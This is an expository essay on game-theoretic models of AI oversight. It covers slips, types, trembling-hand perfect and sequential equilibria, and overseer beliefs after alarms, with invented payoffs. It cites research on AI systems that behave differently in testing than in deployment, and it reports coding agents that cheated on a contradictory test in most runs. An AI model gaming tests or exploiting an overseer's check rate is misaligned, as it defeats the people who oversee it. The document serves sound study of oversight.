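# Modelling Small Errors by Developers and Deployed Agents in Multi-Stage Oversight Games

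## What is a multi-stage oversight game, and what counts as an error in it?

An oversight game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one party checks, corrects or stops another that acts on its behalf. Such models use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists used models of this kind long before they were applied to AI. Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime modelled an offender who weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from that paper and builds a game between an AI system that answers questions and a second system that audits the answers.

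Most AI versions include some of these players: a developer, who builds and tests an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as editing code or moving money) and decides whether to release it; the agent itself; and an overseer, either a person or another AI system, who checks or intervenes. The game is multi-stage when the players move in sequence, so that later players have to deal with earlier mistakes. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses at every step either to play, meaning that it acts on its own, or to ask. At the same moment, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. *The Oversight Game* extends the older Off-Switch Game, which covered a single decision about letting a human intervene, to a long run of steps.

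Every such game has a protocol that sets what each party should do at each stage, such as running a test, keeping a log, or halting on an alarm. Any action that breaks the protocol is a departure, whether or not the player intended it.

### The release game

A small invented game illustrates the basic definitions. The developer moves first. It either holds the agent back, which ends the game with nothing gained or lost, or releases it under a protocol. A released agent either complies with the protocol or departs from it. The overseer then decides whether to check, without having seen what the agent did. A check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and stops any departure in time. An unchecked departure lowers it by 1,000.

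| Agent | Overseer | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies | does not check | 0 | 0 |
| complies | checks | 0 | −1 |
| departs | does not check | 1 | −1,000 |
| departs | checks | −4 | −1 |

The payoffs measure how much each player cares about an outcome, and they don't come from any real system. The developer has no payoff in this simple version, but it matters because it chooses what to deploy and in what state.

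The order of moves can be drawn as a game tree, in which each point where a player chooses is a node, each action is a branch, and the payoffs sit at the ends. The overseer has one node after compliance and another after a departure, but it cannot tell which one it is at. Game theorists group nodes that a player cannot tell apart into one information set. The overseer therefore cannot plan to check only if the agent departed, and has to make one decision for both cases. Information sets can constrain the agent too. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) draw a tree in which an evaluator tests an AI system and then may deploy it. A line joins the test and the deployment into one information set, because the system cannot tell which it is in and has to behave the same way in both.

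A strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set where the player might have to move, including those it expects never to reach. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In the release game no pair of fixed choices passes that test. If the agent always complies, the overseer does better by not checking, which saves 1. If the overseer never checks, the agent does better by departing. But if the agent departs, the overseer does better by checking, and if the overseer checks, the agent does better by complying. Both therefore have to randomise. If the overseer checks with probability *c*, the agent gets (1 − *c*) − 4*c* = 1 − 5*c* on average by departing and 0 by complying, and these are equal at *c* = 1/5. If the agent departs with probability *d*, the overseer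 loses 1,000*d* on average by not checking and 1 by checking, and these are equal at *d* = 1/1,000. Once the agent is released, the only equilibrium has the overseer checking one time in five and the agent departing one time in a thousand.

If the agent's loss rises from 4 to 9, the overseer checks only one time in ten, but the agent departs exactly as often as before. In the game Agarwal and colleagues study, stronger penalties likewise deter misconduct but also weaken the auditor's reason to audit. With matching numbers, their equilibrium formula gives the 1/1,000 and the 1/5 above. They also warn that systems that learn by small updates generally do not settle at this kind of equilibrium, so the two figures are a benchmark rather than a forecast.

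Nobody has made an error yet. The agent departs once in a thousand times because departing pays as well as complying.

### Plans for things that never happen

In the next version of the game, an alarm rings if and only if the agent departs. The overseer then either halts the agent and loses 1, or lets it continue and loses 1,000. The agent gets −4 if halted and 1 if left running. If the overseer plans to halt the agent at every alarm, the agent complies and the alarm never rings.

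But the overseer could have a much worse plan and still be in equilibrium. If it halts with probability *h* after an alarm, departing is worth 1 − 5*h* to the agent, so any *h* of one fifth or more is enough to keep the agent compliant. An overseer that plans to ignore four alarms in five therefore satisfies the definition of Nash equilibrium just as well as one that halts every time, because both lose nothing when no alarm rings. Their losses differ only if an alarm does ring, when the first overseer expects to lose 800.2 and the second loses 1.

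*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), distinguishes the equilibrium path, the sequence of moves the players actually make, from the equilibrium, which also includes their replies to moves that nobody makes. Nash equilibrium requires a player's plan to be optimal only along the path, because a careless reply or empty threat off the path doesn't lower that player's payoff.

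That is a serious weakness for safety, because safety plans consist largely of off-path moves, such as whom to wake after an alarm, when to withdraw a model, and what to do with a log that shows tampering. In a good year, most of these instructions are never used, and a solution concept that allows any choice for them does not constrain the part of the plan that matters.

The standard repair is subgame perfection. A subgame consists of a single node that the player there can tell apart from every other node, together with everything that follows it. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. A subgame starts when the alarm sounds, and within it halting loses 1 and carrying on loses 1,000, so only the plan to halt every time is subgame perfect. A small chance of error leads to the same answer. As Rasmusen explains, a player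 is indifferent between replies it will never use only as long as it is certain that it will never use them. If the agent departs by mistake even once in a million times, halting is strictly better.

Subgame perfection is of limited use because a subgame cannot cut across an information set. Rasmusen remarks that the only subgame is therefore often the whole game. Suppose the alarm also rings if the developer has wired it wrongly, and that in equilibrium the developer wires it correctly and the agent complies. An overseer that hears the alarm cannot tell whether the cause is a bad agent or bad wiring, so no subgame starts there, and subgame perfection again allows the plan to sleep through most alarms. To rule out that plan, a modeller needs to specify what the overseer should believe after an event that does not occur in equilibrium.

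Subgame perfection also assumes that everyone will play correctly from the current move on. In Rasmusen's Tremble Game, Smith can go in or stay out, and if he goes in, Jones chooses Up or Down. Going in and staying out are equally good for Smith as long as Jones chooses Up, and both are subgame perfect. But if there is even an infinitesimal chance that Jones will choose Down by accident, Smith stays out. A developer that stands to gain little from a release is in Smith's position if the overseer might make a mistake in the check.

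### Slip, type or noise

There are three ways to model departures that don't result from strategic calculation, each with its own assumptions.

A slip, or tremble, is a departure that the player did not intend. For example, the agent means to comply but, with some small probability, does something else. In *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017), each player makes mistakes with a small but strictly positive probability, which guarantees that play can reach every part of the game tree. To use slips, the modeller has to assume that the player has an intended action, choose how often the player fails to take it, and (in the usual versions) treat one slip as no evidence about the next. Modellers represent slips with a perturbed game, a copy of the game in which every action has at least some small positive probability.

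A type is a hidden, lasting feature of a player that determines its aims or its private knowledge. In Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), the AI system may have an objective that conflicts with its principal's, and the principal, who cannot punish it or restrict its options, tests it before deploying it. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), an aligned AI uses what it knows to help the designer, while an adversarial one can report that its information is worthless. A bad type's departures are deliberate, not accidental. The modeller has to list the possible types, assign each a prior probability, and normally assume that all players share that prior.

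Types need not involve bad motives. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the human private knowledge of what she values and the AI private knowledge of whether its proposed action is sound. Chance fixes both at the start, from a prior that both players know. In one example, a warehouse robot has noticed a broken shelf bracket that the operator cannot see. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%, values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, and so expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot proceed. She would let it proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead with the hazardous grasp without asking. Both players care about the same outcome, and neither makes an error.

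The last way to model errors is as noise in how a player judges its payoffs. The player is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, so mistakes that lose a little payoff are more common than mistakes that lose a lot. Economists call this quantal response. The human in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) chooses this way, and a parameter sets how sharply she responds to differences in value. As it grows, her choices approach the best ones. The modeller needs a formula linking lost payoff to error rates, a value for that parameter, and payoffs whose sizes are meaningful, because the error rate depends on them.

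The choice of error model matters even when the error rates are the same. At the first meeting, an agent that always means to comply but slips once in a thousand releases poses the same risk as an agent drawn from a population in which one in a thousand always departs, and the overseer is indifferent about checking in both cases. After one departure, the chance of another is still one in a thousand if the first was a slip, but another is certain if the agent is a bad type. A noisy agent departs less often as the overseer checks more, whereas a fixed slip rate does not change.

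Some work falls between these categories. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies agents that act optimally on a wrong model of the world and can therefore settle into unsafe behaviour and stay there. The wrong model is not a bad motive, but it persists as a type does, so it is better modelled as a type. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) gives its agents beliefs about how rational the human is, so the other players are uncertain how prone the human is to error.

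### A misconfigured test and a misread instruction

As an example of a developer's error, suppose the protocol allows release only after the agent has passed a test for leaking private files, and an engineer mistakenly runs the test on last month's version. The old version passes, the new one is released, and everyone at later stages acts as if the new one had been tested. No one intended this, so it can reasonably be modelled as a slip at the developer's stage. Real errors of this sort can be tiny. Kovařík and colleagues cite a typo that flipped a sign and caused the language model GPT-2 to maximise inappropriate content, the opposite of what its developers wanted.

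An agent's error can begin with an underspecified instruction. Overman and Bayati test their model on tasks with such instructions, where the risks include giving smart-lock access to the wrong guests. A human assistant might well ask which guests were meant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that AI systems tend to interpret tasks in ways a human employee never would, especially when the instruction relies on unstated assumptions.

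How much of this error belongs to the agent is open to dispute. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents were told to follow a specification and that their work would be accepted when all tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated in 88% of runs overall, with individual rates from 70% to 100%, while two others followed the specification unprompted. When the researchers added one sentence stating which demand came first, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. An 88% rate is too high to treat as a tremble, meaning a small random mistake. The five models usually resolved the ambiguity the same way, and one sentence stopped the cheating, so it is more useful to model the error as one made by whoever wrote the instruction. In a multi-stage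 game, the repair then belongs to the stage where the instruction is written.

### Slips in published models of AI

Explicit slips are rare in published game models of AI. Overman and Bayati's definition of the game has no term for them. Their agent may propose a harmful action because its underlying policy is imperfect, but if it chooses to ask, it always does. (The ε in their "ε-Nash equilibrium" is the most that a player could gain by changing its strategy, not a probability of error.) Tong's definition has no slips either. Kovařík and colleagues come closer by noting that an aligned AI might sometimes make mistakes, so one bad test result need not prove bad aims. However, their formal model leaves out these honest mistakes and adds an action called "pretend", with which a misaligned system serves its own ends at no risk of detection.

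There are a few exceptions, and there may be others that are harder to find. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines an equilibrium that allows for small mistakes and illustrates it with two robots, though not in an oversight setting.

The clearest exception is an appendix to the paper by Agarwal and colleagues. It flips the answering system's behaviour with probability ε, so that a system that means to give a true answer sometimes gives a false one, and vice versa. I applied their formulas to the release game's numbers, assuming a judge that never errs. As long as ε is below one in a thousand, departures still total one in a thousand, because the agent deliberately departs less often as accidental departures increase, and the overseer checks about one time in five. Once ε passes one in a thousand, the agent always means to comply, but the overseer checks every time, about five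 times as often as before. Agarwal and colleagues call this outcome undesirable wherever checks take a lot of resources.

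## How is a slip written into a game?

In the alarm example, a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken departure was enough to rule out an overseer that plans to sleep through most alarms. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, turned this kind of argument into a general definition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). He had introduced subgame perfection in 1965 under the name "perfect", but later found that it still allowed unreasonable plans for parts of the game that play never reaches. He renamed the old concept and kept "perfect" for a stricter one, which economists now call trembling-hand perfection.

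As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, Selten's remedy was to eliminate unreached information sets. If every player sometimes errs, play can reach any information set, so every part of a plan has some chance of mattering.

### The perturbed game

The construction starts at a single information set, where the player has a small probability ε of suffering what Selten called "momentary insanity". When this happens, an unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action instead, giving each available action some positive probability σ. A player that intends to take an action with probability *s* takes it with probability (1 − ε)*s* + εσ. Suppose an agent always means to comply, lapses once in 500 decisions, and during a lapse is as likely to depart as to comply. It departs with probability 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001.

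Selten assumed that ε does not depend on which move the player intended, and that lapses at different information sets are independent, whether the sets belong to one player or several.

Because εσ is the lowest probability an action can have, a modeller can drop the story about insanity and impose a minimum directly. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) defines the perturbed game this way. Every action gets a positive minimum probability, and the minimums at each information set add up to less than 1, so the player still has a choice. The tree, payoffs and information do not change.

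In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intentions are the best available at every information set, given that all players, including that player, sometimes slip. At least one such equilibrium exists for any choice of minimums. The modeller then lowers the minimums towards zero and finds an equilibrium at each level. A set of strategies in the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of equilibria found this way.

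In the alarm game, the agent now occasionally departs, so the alarm sometimes rings. The overseer then loses far less by halting, so it intends to halt and continues only with the minimum probability. Because a halt is almost certain, the agent intends to comply. As the minimums shrink, these equilibria converge to full compliance and a halt at every alarm. No such sequence converges to the plan to ignore four alarms in five.

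Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium, and that every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect. Perfect recall means that a player never forgets its own earlier moves or anything it once knew. According to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014), Selten argued that sequential games without perfect recall are misspecified and that modellers should reject them. That rule would exclude some models of AI testing, because a system that cannot tell deployment from testing has in effect forgotten the test by the time it is deployed.

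Trembling-hand perfection requires an equilibrium to survive only one sequence of vanishing slips, so, as van Damme points out, it may fail under others. Proving that a safety protocol is trembling-hand perfect therefore shows that it holds up against some pattern of rare errors, which may not be the pattern its developers produce.

### Selten's Horse

An overseer that cannot tell a bad agent from bad wiring is in much the same position as player 3 in the game Selten used to show the gap in subgame perfection. *Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025) studies this game, known as Selten's Horse. Each player chooses L or R if its turn comes.

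| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | does not move | L | 0, 0, 0 |
| L | does not move | R | 3, 2, 2 |
| R | L | L | 0, 0, 1 |
| R | L | R | 4, 4, 0 |
| R | R | does not move | 1, 1, 1 |

Player 3 moves in the first four rows, without knowing whether player 1 or player 2 sent the game its way.

Suppose player 1 plays L, player 3 plays R, and player 2 plans to play R if it gets to move. Switching would cut player 1's payoff from 3 to 1 and player 3's from 2 to 0. Player 2 never moves, so its plan doesn't affect its payoff. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect, because the only subgame is the whole game. Any smaller part of the tree would split player 3's information set.

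Yet player 2's plan to play R makes no sense, because if player 2 gets to move and player 3 plays R, L is worth 4 to player 2 and R is worth 1. Player 1 stays with L only because it expects player 2 to choose the worse action. If player 2 planned L instead, player 1 could get 4 by switching to R.

The problem appears when player 1 means to play L but occasionally plays R by mistake. Player 2 then sometimes gets to move, and playing L is worth nearly 4 to it. Player 2 therefore intends to play L in every perturbed game near this equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not a limit of equilibria of perturbed games. In the equilibria that survive, players 1 and 2 play R, player 3 would play R at most a quarter of the time, and everyone gets 1, which is less than any of them gets in the equilibrium that Selten rejected.

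Player 3's best move depends on how often player 1 slips relative to player 2. When the others mean to play R, player 3 moves only after a mistake. If player 1 made it, player 3 gets 2 more from R than from L, and if player 2 made it, player 3 gets 1 more from L than from R. So player 3 prefers L only if player 2 slips at least about twice as often as player 1. If both slip at the same small rate ε, player 3 would prefer R, which would tempt player 2 to play L on purpose. In equilibrium, player 3 must then play R exactly a quarter of the time, and player 2 must play L with a total probability of about 2ε, half accidental and half deliberate.

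Neugebauer and colleagues, who included Selten until his death, ran the game with 378 participants between 2010 and 2021 and found that few plays ended in the outcome of the perfect equilibrium. Among strangers who met in changing groups for 50 periods, 17% of plays ended there and 37% ended in the outcome of the unreasonable equilibrium. When the same three people stayed together, the figures were 10% and 73%. More than half the time, player 2 gave R a probability below one third, which is too low for any equilibrium. The experiments therefore support Selten's objection to player 2's plan but not his prediction for the whole game. Players 1 and 3 often did not react to player 2's choice because they cannot see it when player 1 plays L. This suggests that trembling-hand perfection is useful for screening out bad plans but may not reliably predict what a human overseer will do.

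### A slip in one step or in the whole plan

To keep slips independent, Selten treated each player as a team. In the agent normal form, a separate "agent" (a term from economics, unrelated to AI) chooses at each information set, with the same payoffs as the player it belongs to. Van Damme notes that an equilibrium of a sequential game is perfect exactly when it is perfect in the agent normal form. For example, a developer who configures a test and later decides whether to release becomes two players with the same payoffs. If the first misconfigures the test, the second is no more likely to misread the result.

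This has the odd consequence that everyone still expects a player to intend its best move next, however many mistakes it has made. Van Damme calls this assumption persistent rationality and reports strong criticism of it. The economist Philip Reny, for example, argued that once somebody has made a plainly irrational move, the players can no longer all take one another's rationality for granted.

Alternatively, a player can slip once, when it chooses a plan for the whole game, and then carry out the wrong plan without further error. Normal-form perfection models slips in the choice of a complete plan, while extensive-form perfection models slips at individual information sets. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) lists the two as separate concepts.

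A slip can be modelled as an error at each step or as an error in choosing a whole plan, and the two models can give very different predictions. Suppose an agent means to comply and then keep an honest log, but could depart, erase the log, or do both. If it slips independently once in a thousand times at each step, it does both only once in a million times, and after a departure the log is intact in 999 cases out of 1,000. If it instead slips in choosing the plan, and picks each of the three wrong plans once in a thousand times, the log is missing after half of all departures. An overseer that relies on logs to investigate departures would want to know which model applies.

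Van Damme gives a case in which the two kinds of slip lead to different equilibria. Player 1 can stop the game, which gives each player 2, or continue, in which case both players know it and choose simultaneously. After continuing, player 1 always does better with move *t* than with its other move, *b*. If slips occur step by step, player 2 expects *t* even after an unplanned continuation and chooses the reply that gives player 1 a payoff of 3, so player 1 continues. If slips occur in plans, player 2 may believe that "continue and play *b*" is a much more likely mistake than "continue and play *t*". It can then reasonably choose a different reply, which would give player 1 at most 1, so player 1 stops. Normal-form perfection therefore allows an equilibrium that is not subgame perfect.

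A slip in the plan is close to a type, the hidden and lasting feature of a player described earlier. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, studies equilibria that can be approximated by nearby games with slightly different payoffs and a small chance of facing a "behavioural type". He shows that when payoffs have no special coincidences, these are the same as the normal-form perfect equilibria. If an agent misreads its instructions at the start and acts on the misreading throughout, this model describes it better than Selten's independent lapses do. Among other refinements, proper equilibrium treats mistakes as much less likely when they hurt the player more, and quasi-perfect equilibrium lets a player ignore its own future mistakes.

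### Slips in influence diagrams

Some AI researchers draw games as influence diagrams instead of trees. These are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show what affects what and what each player sees when it decides. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* explains that a diagram often contains more subgames than the corresponding tree because its arrows also show which facts are irrelevant to a decision. The extra subgames make subgame perfection more useful, but slips still matter.

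The definition in that paper closely follows Selten's. A perturbation vector contains a number between 0 and 1 for every option at every decision, for each combination of facts the player might observe there. In the perturbed game, the player has to choose that option in that situation with at least that probability. A set of policies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of Nash equilibria of a sequence of perturbed games, one from each game, as the largest entry of the perturbation vector goes to zero.

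In the paper's example, robot one fulfils orders in a warehouse and can move quickly or slowly. Robot two sees robot one's speed and then decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs breakages but may get in robot one's way. Suppose robot two patrols exactly when robot one has moved quickly. Robot one's average payoff is then 2 at either speed, and moving slowly is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. But if robot two mistakenly fails to patrol after a quick move with probability ε, moving quickly is worth 2 + 2ε to robot one. If robot two mistakenly patrols after a slow move with probability ε′, moving slowly is worth 2 − ε′. Robot one therefore prefers to move quickly however small the two probabilities are, and only the equilibrium in which it moves quickly is trembling-hand perfect.

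The paper adds that in any game with two agents, the definition rules out weakly dominated policies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This is true when each agent decides once, as the robots do, but not in general. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, give a two-player game in which one player can keep the move or hand it to its opponent. Keeping it and choosing well is at least as good whatever the opponent does. Handing it over is still part of a perfect equilibrium, because the player may think its own next slip is more likely than its opponent's.

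### Slips in the release game

The results below are calculated from the release game's invented payoffs. Suppose first that the agent always means to comply but departs by mistake with probability *e*. On average the overseer loses 1,000*e* if it doesn't check and 1 if it does, so checking is better only if *e* is greater than 1/1,000. In general, the threshold is the loss from checking divided by the loss that a check prevents. If an unchecked departure lost the overseer a million, checking would be better once slips were more common than one in a million.

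As *e* goes to zero, it eventually falls below any positive threshold, so the overseer never checks. The trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is the same as the equilibrium without slips.

The result changes if checking is free. Without slips, the overseer loses nothing whether it checks or not, so the two choices are tied. Any slip rate *e* above zero breaks the tie, because not checking loses 1,000*e*. Even at a slip rate of one in a billion, the difference of a millionth of a unit is enough to make checking the only choice that survives in the limit as *e* goes to zero.

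Vanishing slips can settle what an overseer should do after an alarm, just as they can settle whether it should check when checking doesn't lower its payoff. Halting the agent lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, but only after the alarm, when the slip has already happened and its earlier probability no longer matters. When a check lowers the payoff on every release, whether or not there is anything to find, vanishing slips can't settle how often the overseer should check, so the modeller has to give *e* a numerical value.

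Now suppose the agent is strategic and has the payoffs in the release game's table. In the perturbed game, it departs with probability at least *e* and can deliberately depart more often. As in the earlier calculation with Agarwal and colleagues' formulas, the total probability of departure stays at 1/1,000 as long as *e* is below that.

Suppose *e* is 0.0004 and the agent keeps departing deliberately once in a thousand times. The total is then about 0.0014, so the overseer checks every release. Each deliberate departure gets the agent −4, so it would do better to stop. But if it holds back so much that the total falls below 0.001, the overseer stops checking, and the agent would do better to depart. In the only equilibrium, the agent cuts its deliberate departures to about 0.0006, which keeps the total at 0.001, and the overseer still checks one release in five.

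Once *e* is above 1/1,000, all departures are slips, so the total rate is always whichever is larger, *e* or 0.001.

| Slips per 10,000 releases | Well-meaning agent: checks | Strategic agent: deliberate departures per 10,000 | Strategic agent: all departures per 10,000 | Strategic agent: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 10 | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| 4 | never | 6 | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| 20 | always | 0 | 20 | always |

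Below the threshold, making the agent more careful reduces departures only if the agent means well. Cutting slips from nine in 10,000 to one in 10,000 makes a well-meaning agent's departures nine times rarer. A strategic agent replaces the missing slips with deliberate departures, so its total rate doesn't change. Reducing the payoff lost to each check from 1 to 0.5 would lower that total to one in 2,000.

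The overseer can offset its own slips in the same way. If it sometimes forgets a planned check, it can plan slightly more checks and still check one release in five. In this version of the game, small slips by either player leave both overall rates unchanged, and the limit as the slips vanish is the original equilibrium. Offsetting slips exactly requires the players to know each other's payoffs and slip rates, which is a strong assumption for a newly released agent.

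The developer's slips can also raise the risk above the threshold at which the overseer should check. Suppose a well-meaning agent slips six times in 10,000 releases, and the developer equally often releases the wrong version, which always departs. Neither rate justifies a check by itself. If the slips are independent, as in the agent normal form, the chance of at least one is about 0.0012, and the overseer should check every release. If the two slips always occurred together, the chance would be only 0.0006, and the overseer should not check.

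## When something goes wrong, whom should the overseer suspect?

A developer's mistake and an agent's deviation can set off the same alarm, and the overseer may have to respond before it knows which happened. Subgame perfection gives no guidance in such a case, so the overseer needs a belief about who erred.

Suppose the developer configures a monitoring tool and the agent then works under it. An alarm rings if the developer has misconfigured the tool or the agent has departed from the protocol. The overseer learns only that the alarm rang. The overseer can either halt the agent or leave it running and repair the configuration. The payoffs are the overseer's, and they are invented.

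| Who is at fault | Overseer halts the agent | Overseer repairs the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| the agent | 0 | −20 |
| the developer | −10 | 0 |

If both are at fault, the agent's row applies. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is at fault. Halting is then worth −10(1 − *p*) on average and repairing −20*p*, so halting is better when *p* is greater than 1/3.

Suppose the developer and the agent both intend to follow the protocol and would gain nothing by breaking it. In equilibrium the alarm never rings, so the overseer can't determine *p* from the equilibrium strategies alone.

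### Beliefs as part of the equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the prediction. Their concept applies to an assessment, which combines a strategy for each player with a belief system. The belief system assigns probabilities to the nodes in each information set, summing to 1 within each set. At the alarm, the belief system is specified by the number *p*.

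A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent. It is sequentially rational if, at every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy for the rest of the game is the best available given the player's beliefs there and the other players' strategies. Suppose the overseer could also ignore the alarm, and that ignoring it pays −30 whoever is at fault. Halting and repairing each pay at least −20, so ignoring the alarm is never the best choice, whatever the value of *p*. Sequential rationality therefore rules out an overseer that plans to ignore the alarm, which subgame perfection could not do here.

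Consistency limits what the overseer may believe. At an information set that play sometimes reaches, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each node as the chance of reaching that node divided by the chance of reaching the set. For an alarm that never rings in equilibrium, both chances are zero, so the rule is undefined. Kreps and Wilson solved this with slips like Selten's. They took a sequence of strategies that approaches the equilibrium strategies, each giving every action a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule yields a belief at every information set. An assessment is consistent if its beliefs are the limit of these beliefs for at least one such sequence.

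Trembling-hand perfection uses slips more strictly than sequential equilibrium does. It requires each player's intended strategy to be optimal in every perturbed game along the sequence, while sequential equilibrium uses slips only to generate beliefs and requires strategies to be optimal only in the limit. In the release game with free checks and a well-meaning agent, trembling-hand perfection requires the overseer to check. Sequential equilibrium also allows the overseer never to check, because in the limit it is certain that the agent complied, so checking and not checking are equally good.

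Such ties are unusual. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and Kreps and Wilson showed that the two concepts coincide for almost all payoffs. They also considered sequential equilibrium "vastly easier" to verify. Dilmé (2023), in *A characterization of consistent assessments using power sequences of strategy profiles*, gives another reason to use it, which is that sequential equilibria are the predictions of an observer who knows neither the exact payoffs nor the exact chance of a slip. Most people who model AI oversight are in that position.

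### Slips that vanish at different speeds

Suppose the agent makes errors at rate *e* and the developer at the much lower rate *e*². After an alarm, the probability that the agent is at fault is about *e*/(*e* + *e*²), which equals 1/(1 + *e*). This is about 99% when *e* is 0.01 and approaches 1 as *e* goes to zero, so the overseer should halt the agent.

If the developer slips at rate *e* and the agent at rate *e*², the probability that the agent caused a given failure is about *e*/(1 + *e*). This is about 1% when *e* is 0.01, and it approaches zero as *e* does. The overseer should therefore suspect the developer and repair the configuration.

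Both sequences of slips approach the same strategies, in which nobody makes a mistake, so both beliefs are consistent. The game has one sequential equilibrium in which the overseer would halt the agent at every alarm and another in which it never would.

Intermediate beliefs are possible too. If the agent's slip rate stays at *k* times the developer's as both go to zero, *p* approaches *k*/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 1/2 the overseer is indifferent. Consistency therefore puts no limit on *p* in this game.

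Dilmé's result helps show where such freedom comes from. He proves that mistakes of one simple form can generate every consistent assessment. At step *n* of the sequence, each mistake has probability *xn*^(−*y*), so a larger exponent *y* makes the mistake vanish faster. To find the belief at an information set, a modeller adds up the exponents of the mistakes needed to reach each node. Only the nodes with the lowest total get any probability, and the multipliers *x* determine how it is split among them. If the agent's exponent is 1 and the developer's is 2, the overseer blames only the agent.

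Consistency is more restrictive when there are several information sets. The same sequence of slips must generate the beliefs at all of them, so two overseers that hear the same alarm must assign the same probability to the agent being at fault. Pimienta (2009) connects consistency with strategic independence, the assumption that different players choose their strategies independently. Because of this independence, an overseer that inspects the tool and finds it misconfigured cannot treat the developer's mistake as evidence that the agent also departed from its strategy. Dilmé notes that modellers who use looser concepts combining strategies with beliefs often have to add such restrictions themselves.

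Even so, consistency has had critics from the start. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) reports that Kreps and Wilson were themselves dissatisfied with the definition, that Kreps later thought it hid many problems, and that Osborne and Rubinstein found it a rather opaque technical assumption.

Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that a consistent belief need not fit any single conjecture about what the other players are doing, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed. The alarm is an example. If both players slip at rate *e*, then as *e* goes to zero the overseer's belief approaches probability one half that only the agent is at fault, one half that only the developer is, and zero that both are. No pair of independent strategies leads to that belief,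 because if each player has some chance of being at fault, there is some chance that both are, and if only one player can be at fault, that player is certainly to blame.

### Fixed rates and false alarms

The overseer's best response depends on the ratio of the slip rates. A theory in which slip rates tend to zero doesn't determine that ratio, so the modeller has to supply numbers. Suppose the agent deviates by mistake with probability 0.0001 and the developer misconfigures the tool with probability 0.001. After an alarm, the probability that the agent is at fault is about 0.0001/0.0011, or 9%. The expected loss is 9.1 from halting and 1.8 from repairing, so the overseer should repair.

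Real alarms also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose this happens with probability 0.01, and a false alarm has the same payoffs as a misconfiguration, so halting the agent loses 10 and repairing loses nothing. The probability that the agent is at fault then falls to about 0.0001/0.0111, or 0.9%.

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones and includes a tool that raises a mistaken alarm only if the developer gets two separate settings wrong, each with probability 0.001. The innocent causes are the developer's mistakes and, where they occur, false alarms.

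| Agent's slip rate | Rate of innocent causes | Probability that the agent is at fault | Average loss from halting | Average loss from repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9% | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.011 (with false alarms) | 0.9% | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 (two settings) | 99% | 0.1 | 19.8 |

In the last three rows the agent is equally careful, yet the probability that it caused the alarm ranges from under 1% to 99%. If the innocent explanation requires two independent mistakes by the developer, it is a thousand times less likely than if it required only one, and the agent becomes the obvious suspect. The calculation fails if one misunderstanding leads the developer to get both settings wrong.

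The threshold of 1/3 also depends on how much is lost by repairing after a real departure. If that loss were 2,000 instead of 20, halting would be better whenever *p* was above about 0.5%. The overseer should then halt the agent even in the false-alarm case, where more than 99 alarms in 100 have nothing to do with the agent.

### A departure as a sign of other aims

All these calculations treat a departure as an accident that doesn't change the agent's aims. An overseer might instead conclude that the agent had different aims all along.

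Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, imagined an analyst who knows who moves when and what each player sees, but has slight doubts about the payoffs and about what the players know of them. They modelled these doubts by adding alternative versions of the game. Chance picks a version at the start, almost always the original, and some players may know more than others about which it is. Fudenberg and his coauthors then asked which equilibria of the original game are close to a strict equilibrium (one where each player's strategy is their only best reply) of such a nearby game.

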